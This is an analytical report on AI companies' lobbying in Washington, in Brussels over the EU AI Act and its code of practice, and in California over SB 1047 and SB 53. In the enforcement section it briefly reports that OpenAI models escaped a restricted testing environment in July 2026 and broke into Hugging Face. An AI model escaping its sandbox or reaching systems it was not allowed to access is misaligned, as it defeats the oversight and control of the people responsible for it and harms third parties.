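The larger companies were already spending much more. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025, the most of any company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, spent seven times as much in 2025 as in 2024. The table gives spending in millions of dollars.

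| | 2025, full year | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 13.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | steady | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more than $1 million on lobbying in a quarter for the first time in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported that several AI companies then cut back. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both spent record amounts, up from $360,000 and $560,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The Next Web's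 *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported that both set records again in the second quarter, when Anthropic also overtook Nvidia.

Companies filed their reports for the third quarter of 2026 in October. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta spent $5.9 million, again the most of any big technology company. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The Albanian news site 24 ore, in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), put the same three companies' combined spending at nearly $6 million and reported that each company had spent a record amount.

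The two totals almost certainly cover different things. If $7.5 million was a 23% rise, the Project On Government Oversight must have counted about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three amounts in the table add up to only $4.42 million. A likely explanation is that it added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* may have done the same, since it puts Anthropic's spending for the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, while the company reported $840,000. If a company's own total already includes those fees, adding them counts the same money twice. Either way, spending rose in the third quarter, but totals from different sources can't be reliably compared.

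### Why the totals mislead

Meta spends about three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic, but not all of it goes to AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy. Axios (2025) reported that they had lobbied on misinformation and radio spectrum a year earlier. If a third of Meta's $5.99 million went to AI, that would be about $2 million, almost exactly what Anthropic spent in total. Meta doesn't have to disclose the true share, which could be much higher or lower.

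Corporate structure also affects the figures. Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that the reform group Issue One counted $4.13 million for Alphabet as a whole in the first quarter of 2026. Axios reported $2.9 million for Google in the same quarter.

Some counts of AI lobbying are based on keyword searches of the reports rather than company totals. For *Generative Influence* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers" and found more than 3,500 people lobbying on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. That number shows how widely AI comes up in federal lobbying, but not how many lobbyists work for AI companies. Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues, for example, had all listed AI in their disclosures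 by 2023.

Federal reports also omit most of what companies do in the states, where lobbyists report under separate state rules. This gap matters more now that OpenAI has moved effort to the states. Bordelon (2026) reports in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI's Chris Lehane adopted a plan he calls "reverse federalism", which is to get enough states to pass AI safety laws the industry can accept. If the plan works, OpenAI could gain influence over AI law while its federal spending stays flat. California filings can also include information that the federal form doesn't. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) filed a statement there that names a political committee it sponsors, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, and lists the owners behind its operating company.

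Trade associations file their own lobbying reports, so the $420,000 that the Data Center Coalition spent in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, appears under its name and not its members'. The reports can also leave out executives, because they name only people who acted as lobbyists. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would meet Trump administration officials and lawmakers from both parties. Such meetings may matter more than a month of calls from staff, but they need not be reported under his name.

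Lobbying totals also exclude advertising to the public, research grants and donations to advocacy groups, which can be far larger. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is more than five times the federal lobbying spending it reported from the start of 2024 to June 2026.

Combined totals for AI companies' lobbying spending can hide disagreements between them. In Illinois, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI backed competing bills in spring 2026, as Munis reported. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", referring to both lobbying and campaign donations. Lobbying reports can't support his claim because they don't show which side a company took, and Anthropic's donations to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards contradict it.

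### Whether companies are matching each other

Lobbying could itself become a race if two companies each fear losing a policy fight to a better-connected competitor. Both might spend more every year without either gaining an advantage. In that case, when one company raises its spending, the other should follow a quarter or two later, and the ratio of their spending should stay fairly steady. Both should also lobby on the same bills.

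If events in Washington affect every company, lobbying spending should rise and fall in the same quarters across companies. If each company is mostly dealing with its own problems, its spending should jump when it gets into trouble, whatever its competitors do.

OpenAI's increase in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2025 looks more like a response to shared events than an attempt to match Anthropic. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $920,000 in the second quarter, and OpenAI's rose by about half in the third, from roughly $620,000 to $920,000. (The $620,000 is the $2.1 million that Issue One (2025) counted for OpenAI's first nine months, minus the first and third quarters.) Nvidia tripled its spending in the third quarter, and all three companies cut back in the fourth.

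The rest of the series poorly fits the idea that the companies match each other's spending. For every dollar OpenAI spent, Anthropic spent about 64 cents in the first quarter of 2025, $1.48 in the second, 94 cents in the fourth, and $1.64 in the second quarter of 2026. In that last quarter, Nvidia spent a third less than at its 2025 peak, while the two AI developers set records. Microsoft's spending barely changed, from $2.5 million in the third quarter of 2024, according to Axios' *Tech zeroes in on year-end bills in Q3* (2024), to $2.69 million in the second quarter of 2026.

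Anthropic's own disputes better explain the rise in its lobbying spending. That spending nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, when the company was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and it listed defence procurement and its "acceptable use policy" among the topics it lobbied on. The next increase came in the quarter when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. OpenAI had a smaller problem that quarter, a government delay to its latest model, and its spending grew more slowly. Lobbyists and political experts told the Financial Times something similar, that the industry faces more political fights and is building a permanent presence in Washington, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Lobbyists have an interest in saying that companies need more lobbying, but the timing of the increases supports their explanation.

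Six quarters of data on two fast-growing companies can't rule out that they were, to some extent, matching each other's lobbying. Both were also preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to seek political support in Washington. The best evidence of matching would be two companies repeatedly increasing their lobbying on opposite sides of the same bill. But OpenAI named no bills in its report for the end of 2025, and neither company has to disclose which side it took.

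## Europe: the AI Act and its code of practice

European records sometimes show what a company asked for, which US federal lobbying reports don't. Journalists and campaigners have used freedom of information requests to obtain position papers, emails and minutes of meetings about the European Union's AI Act. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes many of these documents. It was written for Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group chooses which passages to publish and usually interprets them as unfavorably as possible, but the quoted words are the companies' own, so outsiders can apply the amendment test.

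The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems according to their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and law enforcement, and left most others almost unregulated. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each prepared its own version. The three institutions settle their differences in closed talks called trilogues.

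The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose AI, systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 that people can use for many tasks. According to Council minutes that Schyns quotes, the Commission had thought a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". In 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed requiring the companies that build these systems to assess them too.

### Model makers or their customers

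Google and Microsoft both objected. Google told the Commission that the French plan "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of general-purpose AI. It wanted the duties to fall on companies that adapt a model for a high-risk use. In a July 2022 paper, Google added that some of the Act's requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, the Council's next chair, that the Act didn't need a section on general-purpose AI.

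This argument is partly right. Suppose a clinic builds a diagnosis tool on GPT-3. OpenAI doesn't know the clinic's patients and can't test the tool on them, but the clinic can't inspect OpenAI's training data or repair a fault in the model. A sensible law would give each party the duties it can carry out, but Google and Microsoft were asking to leave most duties with the customer.

Many of those customers are small companies. BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped create, circulated a letter in September 2022 urging the EU to reject the general-purpose rules. The secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign, and that the alliance advised them not to. Another group, Allied for Startups, signed. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, but it says they have no vote on its positions.

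Under the ally test, BSA and Microsoft pushed the same way in public and private. Corrosive capture best explains this, since moving duties to customers saves the model maker money without keeping any competitor out.

### OpenAI's 2022 paper

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, revealed that OpenAI had made much the same case. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September the company sent officials a seven-page paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it conceded that customers could use the model in high-risk ways.

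The paper contained several specific requests:

- **Generated content.** One draft amendment would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could "falsely appear" to be authentic human work. OpenAI recommended scrapping it, and Parliament left it out of the text it approved in June 2023.
- **Schools and hiring.** OpenAI wanted to exempt uses such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions. Lawmakers later added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".
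- **Safety updates.** OpenAI asked that developers be free to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first waiting for officials to assess it.

Eight months after OpenAI sent the paper, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that he favoured an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. TIME published the paper on 20 June 2023, soon after those speeches.

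The contrast is less damning than it looks, because OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT, and a company can want licences for the most powerful systems without thinking GPT-3 needs one. Altman also criticised the AI Act openly, telling reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, though he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI's public and private views of the Act itself were therefore fairly close.

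A better complaint is that OpenAI offered little to replace what it wanted removed. A Commission official familiar with the June 2022 meeting told Perrigo that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Its paper then described OpenAI's voluntary safeguards at length and seemed to suggest they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Leufer objected that the company boasts about its safety practices but refuses when anyone proposes making them the legal minimum. OpenAI did point to one binding duty it could accept, labeling AI-generated content and telling users they are dealing with an AI.

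OpenAI did poorly on the consistency test, though it did not directly contradict itself. On the amendment test, most of its requests would have weakened the Act. The request about safety updates is an exception, because a slow approval process could leave a known fault in place for months.

It is much harder to show that OpenAI changed the law. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for", but Google, Microsoft, several trade associations and the US government had asked for similar things. In December 2022 the Council had already put off deciding how to regulate general-purpose AI. The June 2023 text was Parliament's negotiating position, not the final law.

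### The push for self-regulation

Interest in the Act jumped after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed a high-risk classification for systems that write complex text without human oversight. Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings about AI that month, more than in any other month covered by Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). By June, Parliament had moved to lighter duties for a new category called "foundation models". OpenAI told TIME it supported the new category.

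Companies had much better access than their critics, particularly at the Commission. In the period Corporate Europe Observatory counted in 2023, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI, 84 of them with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Google alone had ten. The gap in Parliament was smaller in earlier years. By January 2023, the consumer organisation BEUC had 18 recorded meetings on AI with members, second only to Google's 28. Most members could choose whether to report their meetings, so the Parliament counts are probably too low.

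During the trilogues, companies proposed replacement wording for individual articles. Meta sent national governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' own working paper, but with a column headed "Meta's suggestion" where the agreed text would go. Microsoft submitted a revised position on 13 October 2023, asking for duties on only the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for such models, which suggests that Microsoft had inside information.

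European start-ups then also opposed the Act. Cédric O, France's former digital minister, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral AI, a French developer founded that spring. He argued that the proposed duties would in effect forbid Europeans from building large language models. He also helped launch an open letter signed by 150 European companies. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* quotes the letter's warning that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

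In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would initially carry no sanctions. France had a developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

Microsoft had warned the Commission about competition from China within days of the first proposal in 2021, while Mistral's supporters warned about competition from American companies. Exempting only small developers would have spared newcomers such as Mistral the fixed costs of compliance. The three governments instead proposed to exempt every developer from binding duties, including Google and OpenAI, which could easily afford to comply.

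The three governments lost on the main point. In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on binding duties for all makers of general-purpose models. The duties are somewhat lighter for open-source models and stricter for models that pose "systemic risk". Negotiators left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The table compares what companies asked for in the trilogues with the Act as adopted in 2024.

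| Request | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: remove references to independent experts | Makers of the riskiest models must test them, with no general duty to use outside experts |
| Microsoft: exempt models not yet on the market | Mostly exempts research and testing before release |
| Microsoft: cover only the most capable models | Basic duties apply more widely |
| Google: reject the separate tier for advanced models | Keeps a stricter tier |
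| Google, Microsoft, Meta: remove copyright disclosure | Makers must publish a summary of their training data |
| Microsoft: limit transparency to images, audio and video; Google: to deepfakes | Chatbot users must also learn that they are dealing with an AI |
| Microsoft: replace environmental impact with energy efficiency | Makers must document energy use |

Companies got the first two changes and part of the last, but none of the others. Google and Microsoft also disagreed about whether to single out advanced models, so the Act could not have satisfied both. The adopted Act was stronger than Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested shortly before the final deal, when it used the heading "An act with no teeth left".

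### When a request corrects a mistake

Companies can reply that asking for changes to a draft is a normal part of lawmaking. Campaigners do it too, and officials often invite it. OpenAI told TIME that it had sent its 2022 comments "at the request of policymakers". Its objection to the amendment on generated content also pointed to a drafting error. Almost anything a chatbot writes could pass for human work, so the amendment could have classified a tool for writing holiday emails as high-risk.

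This reply shows that lobbying on a draft isn't improper in itself, but it doesn't explain why the companies' corrections would so often loosen the rules. If Google, Microsoft and Meta had been looking only for errors, they would probably have found some loopholes to close as well as burdens to remove. Their published requests almost never ask to close a loophole. However, Corporate Europe Observatory had little reason to quote requests for stricter rules, so the full set of requests may be somewhat more balanced than the published ones.

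Whether a request is justified also depends on the clause. Microsoft reasonably argued that requirements for foundation models should be feasible, but removing independent experts is a strange way to achieve this, because it leaves developers to check their own work. The case against copyright disclosure is stronger, since listing every work in a dataset of hundreds of billions of words may be impossible. Lawmakers settled on requiring a summary of the training data, which suggests that they could fix that problem without giving up disclosure.

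### Drafting the code of practice

Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission began writing it in September 2024, and about 1,000 people gave feedback. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

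Model makers had their own workshops with the experts leading work on the code. The European Commission justified these by calling the companies the code's "main addressees". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

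The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the experts should answer. In meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. At that point, one participant recalled, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. But Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other groups heavily outweighed model developers.

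The outside consultants who supported the drafting also had commercial ties to the industry. Wavestone, the lead firm, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict. The consultants mostly organised meetings, according to insiders, but they also summarised written comments for the drafters.

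Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the experts drafting the code to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The experts did so in the third draft. In the final code, it is still not on the compulsory list, which consists of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

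The same draft also softened the copyright chapter. Developers had been required to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others, but now had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The draft also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringement. Google and Microsoft had complained that the earlier measures would "reverse the burden of proof".

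Google and Microsoft clearly fail the amendment test on discrimination. They could argue that a chapter on catastrophic risk should cover only catastrophes, and some safety researchers would agree, but the change still removed a duty. Their lobbying probably mattered, given the match in wording and timing. Companies had unusual leverage because the code is voluntary. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that it would be "a joke" if the large developers refused to sign. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argues that the Commission again gave a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting ended.

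The US government pressed from outside. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Euronews (2025) reported that April.

### Who signed

The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the first signatories.

| Company | Decision | Stated position |
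|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | The code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Signing fits its commitment to safe, accessible AI for Europeans |
| Google | Signed in full | Worried about copyright, slower approvals and trade secrets |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | Had argued that earlier drafts went beyond the Act |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Supports AI safety; the copyright rules overreach |
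| Meta | Refused | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the Act |

Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the law. Meta has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", in the words of the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. Signatories get more legal certainty in return for following the code. (Some US laws also accept compliance with another set of rules.)

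Meta opposed the code consistently in private and in public. It called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, its chief lobbyist publicly threatened not to sign, and it didn't sign. Google also voiced its doubts publicly, both before and after signing. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which fits its public support for safety, though Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes no promise to go further than the code.

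OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but this is weak evidence of sincerity because the final version was easier to accept than the earlier drafts and the underlying duties would have bound them anyway. The campaign groups' reports quote no lobbying papers from Anthropic or xAI, so they give no basis for applying the amendment test to either company. In July 2026, days before the Commission could begin to enforce the rules, OpenAI described how its safety work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

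### Delay and enforcement

Businesses were asking for a delay to the whole Act when the code came out, and the Commission refused, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* records. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) sets the proposal beside what the industry had requested:

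- **Timing.** Meta asked the EU to "first pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act and then reform it. DigitalEurope, a trade association to which all the largest technology companies belong, wanted high-risk duties to wait until a year after technical standards were ready. The Commission proposed postponing them by almost a year and a half.
- **Registration.** A company that decides its own system is not high-risk, despite its listed use, had to enter it in a public database. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish compulsory registration, and the Commission proposed deleting this requirement.
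- **Sensitive data.** Google asked for wider permission to process data such as ethnicity in order to find bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models. The Commission proposed widening the existing permission beyond high-risk systems.

The request to wait for standards is fairly reasonable, because companies can't easily follow standards that nobody has written. Meta's request was much broader and would have stopped duties unrelated to the missing standards. The registration change is the hardest to defend as a correction, because it would have removed the only public record of a decision that companies make about themselves. Google's request could help developers find discrimination but would reduce privacy somewhat, and the campaigners cite research that such methods often fail.

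Those comparisons concern the Commission's proposal, which lawmakers then changed. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to weaken and postpone some duties and to ban AI tools for making sexualised deepfakes (Koever, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026). Parliament approved the result in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Ukrainian business site Економічна правда reports in *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують* that rules for high-risk AI systems due in August 2026 now start in December 2027.

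Not all critics of the delay wanted stricter rules. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the omnibus mostly postponed this problem without fixing it.

The industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose throughout this period. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* puts the digital sector's declared spending at €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft accounted for more than €35 million in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. As with the US totals, not all of that money went on AI.

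Meta didn't get its general pause. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $600 million. Three weeks after enforcement began, the Commission's AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

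The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An incident in July 2026 also exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that describes the breach as a murky case for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

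In 2023, Microsoft asked to exempt models that were not on the market, though nobody has shown that its request led to the exemption. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, opposed treating ChatGPT as high-risk that year. After the break-in, he complained that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like.

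## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed two bills on catastrophic AI risk, both written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The bills had the same sponsor and affected most of the same companies, but imposed different duties, so a company that changed its position was probably reacting to the duties. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 also drew on advice that Newsom had commissioned.

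### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, if the computing power cost over $100 million. It also covered new models made by spending more than $10 million on further training of a covered model. A start-up that spent less had no duties as a developer.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety plan that explained how the developer would test for "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms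 of similar gravity counted too. If the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or put it to ordinary use inside the company.

Independent auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer buying enough to train a covered model.

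SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety plan and whether it had followed the plan, so a weak plan would have been a legal risk.

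### OpenAI's opposition

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks because federal agencies have the expertise, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California.

The point about expertise is reasonable, since few state officials know much about biological weapons. The warning about companies leaving is weaker, because the bill defined developers without reference to where they were based. Moving to Texas would not obviously have exempted a company from the law.

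Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans, but not to the audits, the shutdown duty or the contents of the plans.

The letter also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One backed the new federal AI Safety Institute, and the other two funded research resources and education. None would have put duties like SB 1047's on developers. The year before, Sam Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency, which would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047, but the letter doesn't repeat the request. OpenAI does poorly on the consistency test here. The amendment test is hard to apply because the letter proposes no changes. The letter thanks Wiener's staff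 for "engagement with us over the last several months", but what OpenAI asked for in those conversations isn't public.

### Anthropic's requested amendments

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a much more detailed letter, saying it did not support the bill as it stood but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes.

Its main idea was to punish companies for catastrophes instead of supervising their precautions. Developers would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about whether they followed it, but the state would not decide its contents. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a terrorist or someone else had misused the model.

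Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knows which precautions work. Its executives had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience of building such models could easily require the wrong things. But liability deters companies too little in the cases the bill was about, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

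The table lists Anthropic's main requests and what became of them in each bill.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Effect on the bill | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Weaker | Partly | Fines mainly enforce disclosure and companies' own plans |
| Abolish a planned Frontier Model Division | Weaker | Yes, but other state bodies took over some powers | No new regulator |
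| Weigh the quality of a safety plan in judging reasonable care | Mostly stronger | Yes | No liability rules |
| Make developers publish their plans | Stronger | Yes | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Weaker | No | Yes |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Weaker | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Weaker | No | Yes |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Little effect on safety | Yes | Yes |

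Five of these eight requests would have weakened the bill, so Anthropic mostly fails the amendment test on SB 1047. Some are easy to defend. For example, a company may have more urgent work in the first 72 hours of an emergency than writing to the attorney general. Removing contractors is harder to justify, because people who test models under contract can see dangers too. Anthropic replied that the clause seemed to cover even food vendors, but lawmakers could have fixed that by limiting the clause to contractors who work on safety.

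Anthropic centred its proposal on a liability request that would have exposed the company itself to large claims. This suggests that weakening the bill was not its only aim.

Lawmakers adopted many of the changes in August. On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic said it was not certain of this, and it never asked him to sign. It still disliked the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm had happened, and worried that the state's rules for auditors could draw attention away from safety. It disagreed with OpenAI about who should regulate, writing that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

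Anthropic does somewhat better on the cost test. It described the burden as feasible "for companies like ours" and noted that the bill largely spared smaller developers, so the bill would have done little to keep out newcomers. The bill might still have raised some rivals' costs, because Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind it required and, as Anthropic pointed out in its letter, some competitors had none.

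### Google, Meta and Musk

ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI. Meta had a commercial reason to dislike SB 1047 more than its competitors did. It released its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, and the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care over modified copies as well as originals. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their main models on their own servers, where they could monitor how customers used them. An outsider can therefore infer little from Meta's opposition about how seriously it took the risks.

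Elon Musk unexpectedly supported the bill, writing on X on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. xAI would have had to comply once it trained a large enough model, so the bill could have burdened his own company. But xAI was then well behind OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and a company that is behind can gain from a rule that slows everyone down. Musk's post proposed no amendments, so it can't be used to apply the amendment test to xAI.

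### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom (2024) then vetoed it, mainly because it selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people use an AI system and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one.

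He did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote in his message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress does nothing, and he rejected the view that the state has no role in addressing national security risks.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, uses the same computing threshold and gives no more weight to where people use a system. It also adds a revenue threshold, so it focuses even more on the largest developers. Either Newsom changed his mind about size, or size was not his main objection to SB 1047.

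Industry pressure is one possible explanation for Newsom's veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged him to veto the bill as premature (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Eight members of Congress from California had also written to him, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him afterwards. Newsom's veto message opens by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This shows that he heard the industry's case and cared about its presence in the state, but not that he would have signed the bill without the lobbying. The outcome test therefore gives no firm answer on SB 1047.

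### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for recommendations. Their June 2025 report proposed "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and the state checks their claims. In July, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow this approach and announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

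The law applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties fall only on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A large developer must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

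| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company decides what it contains |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
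| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
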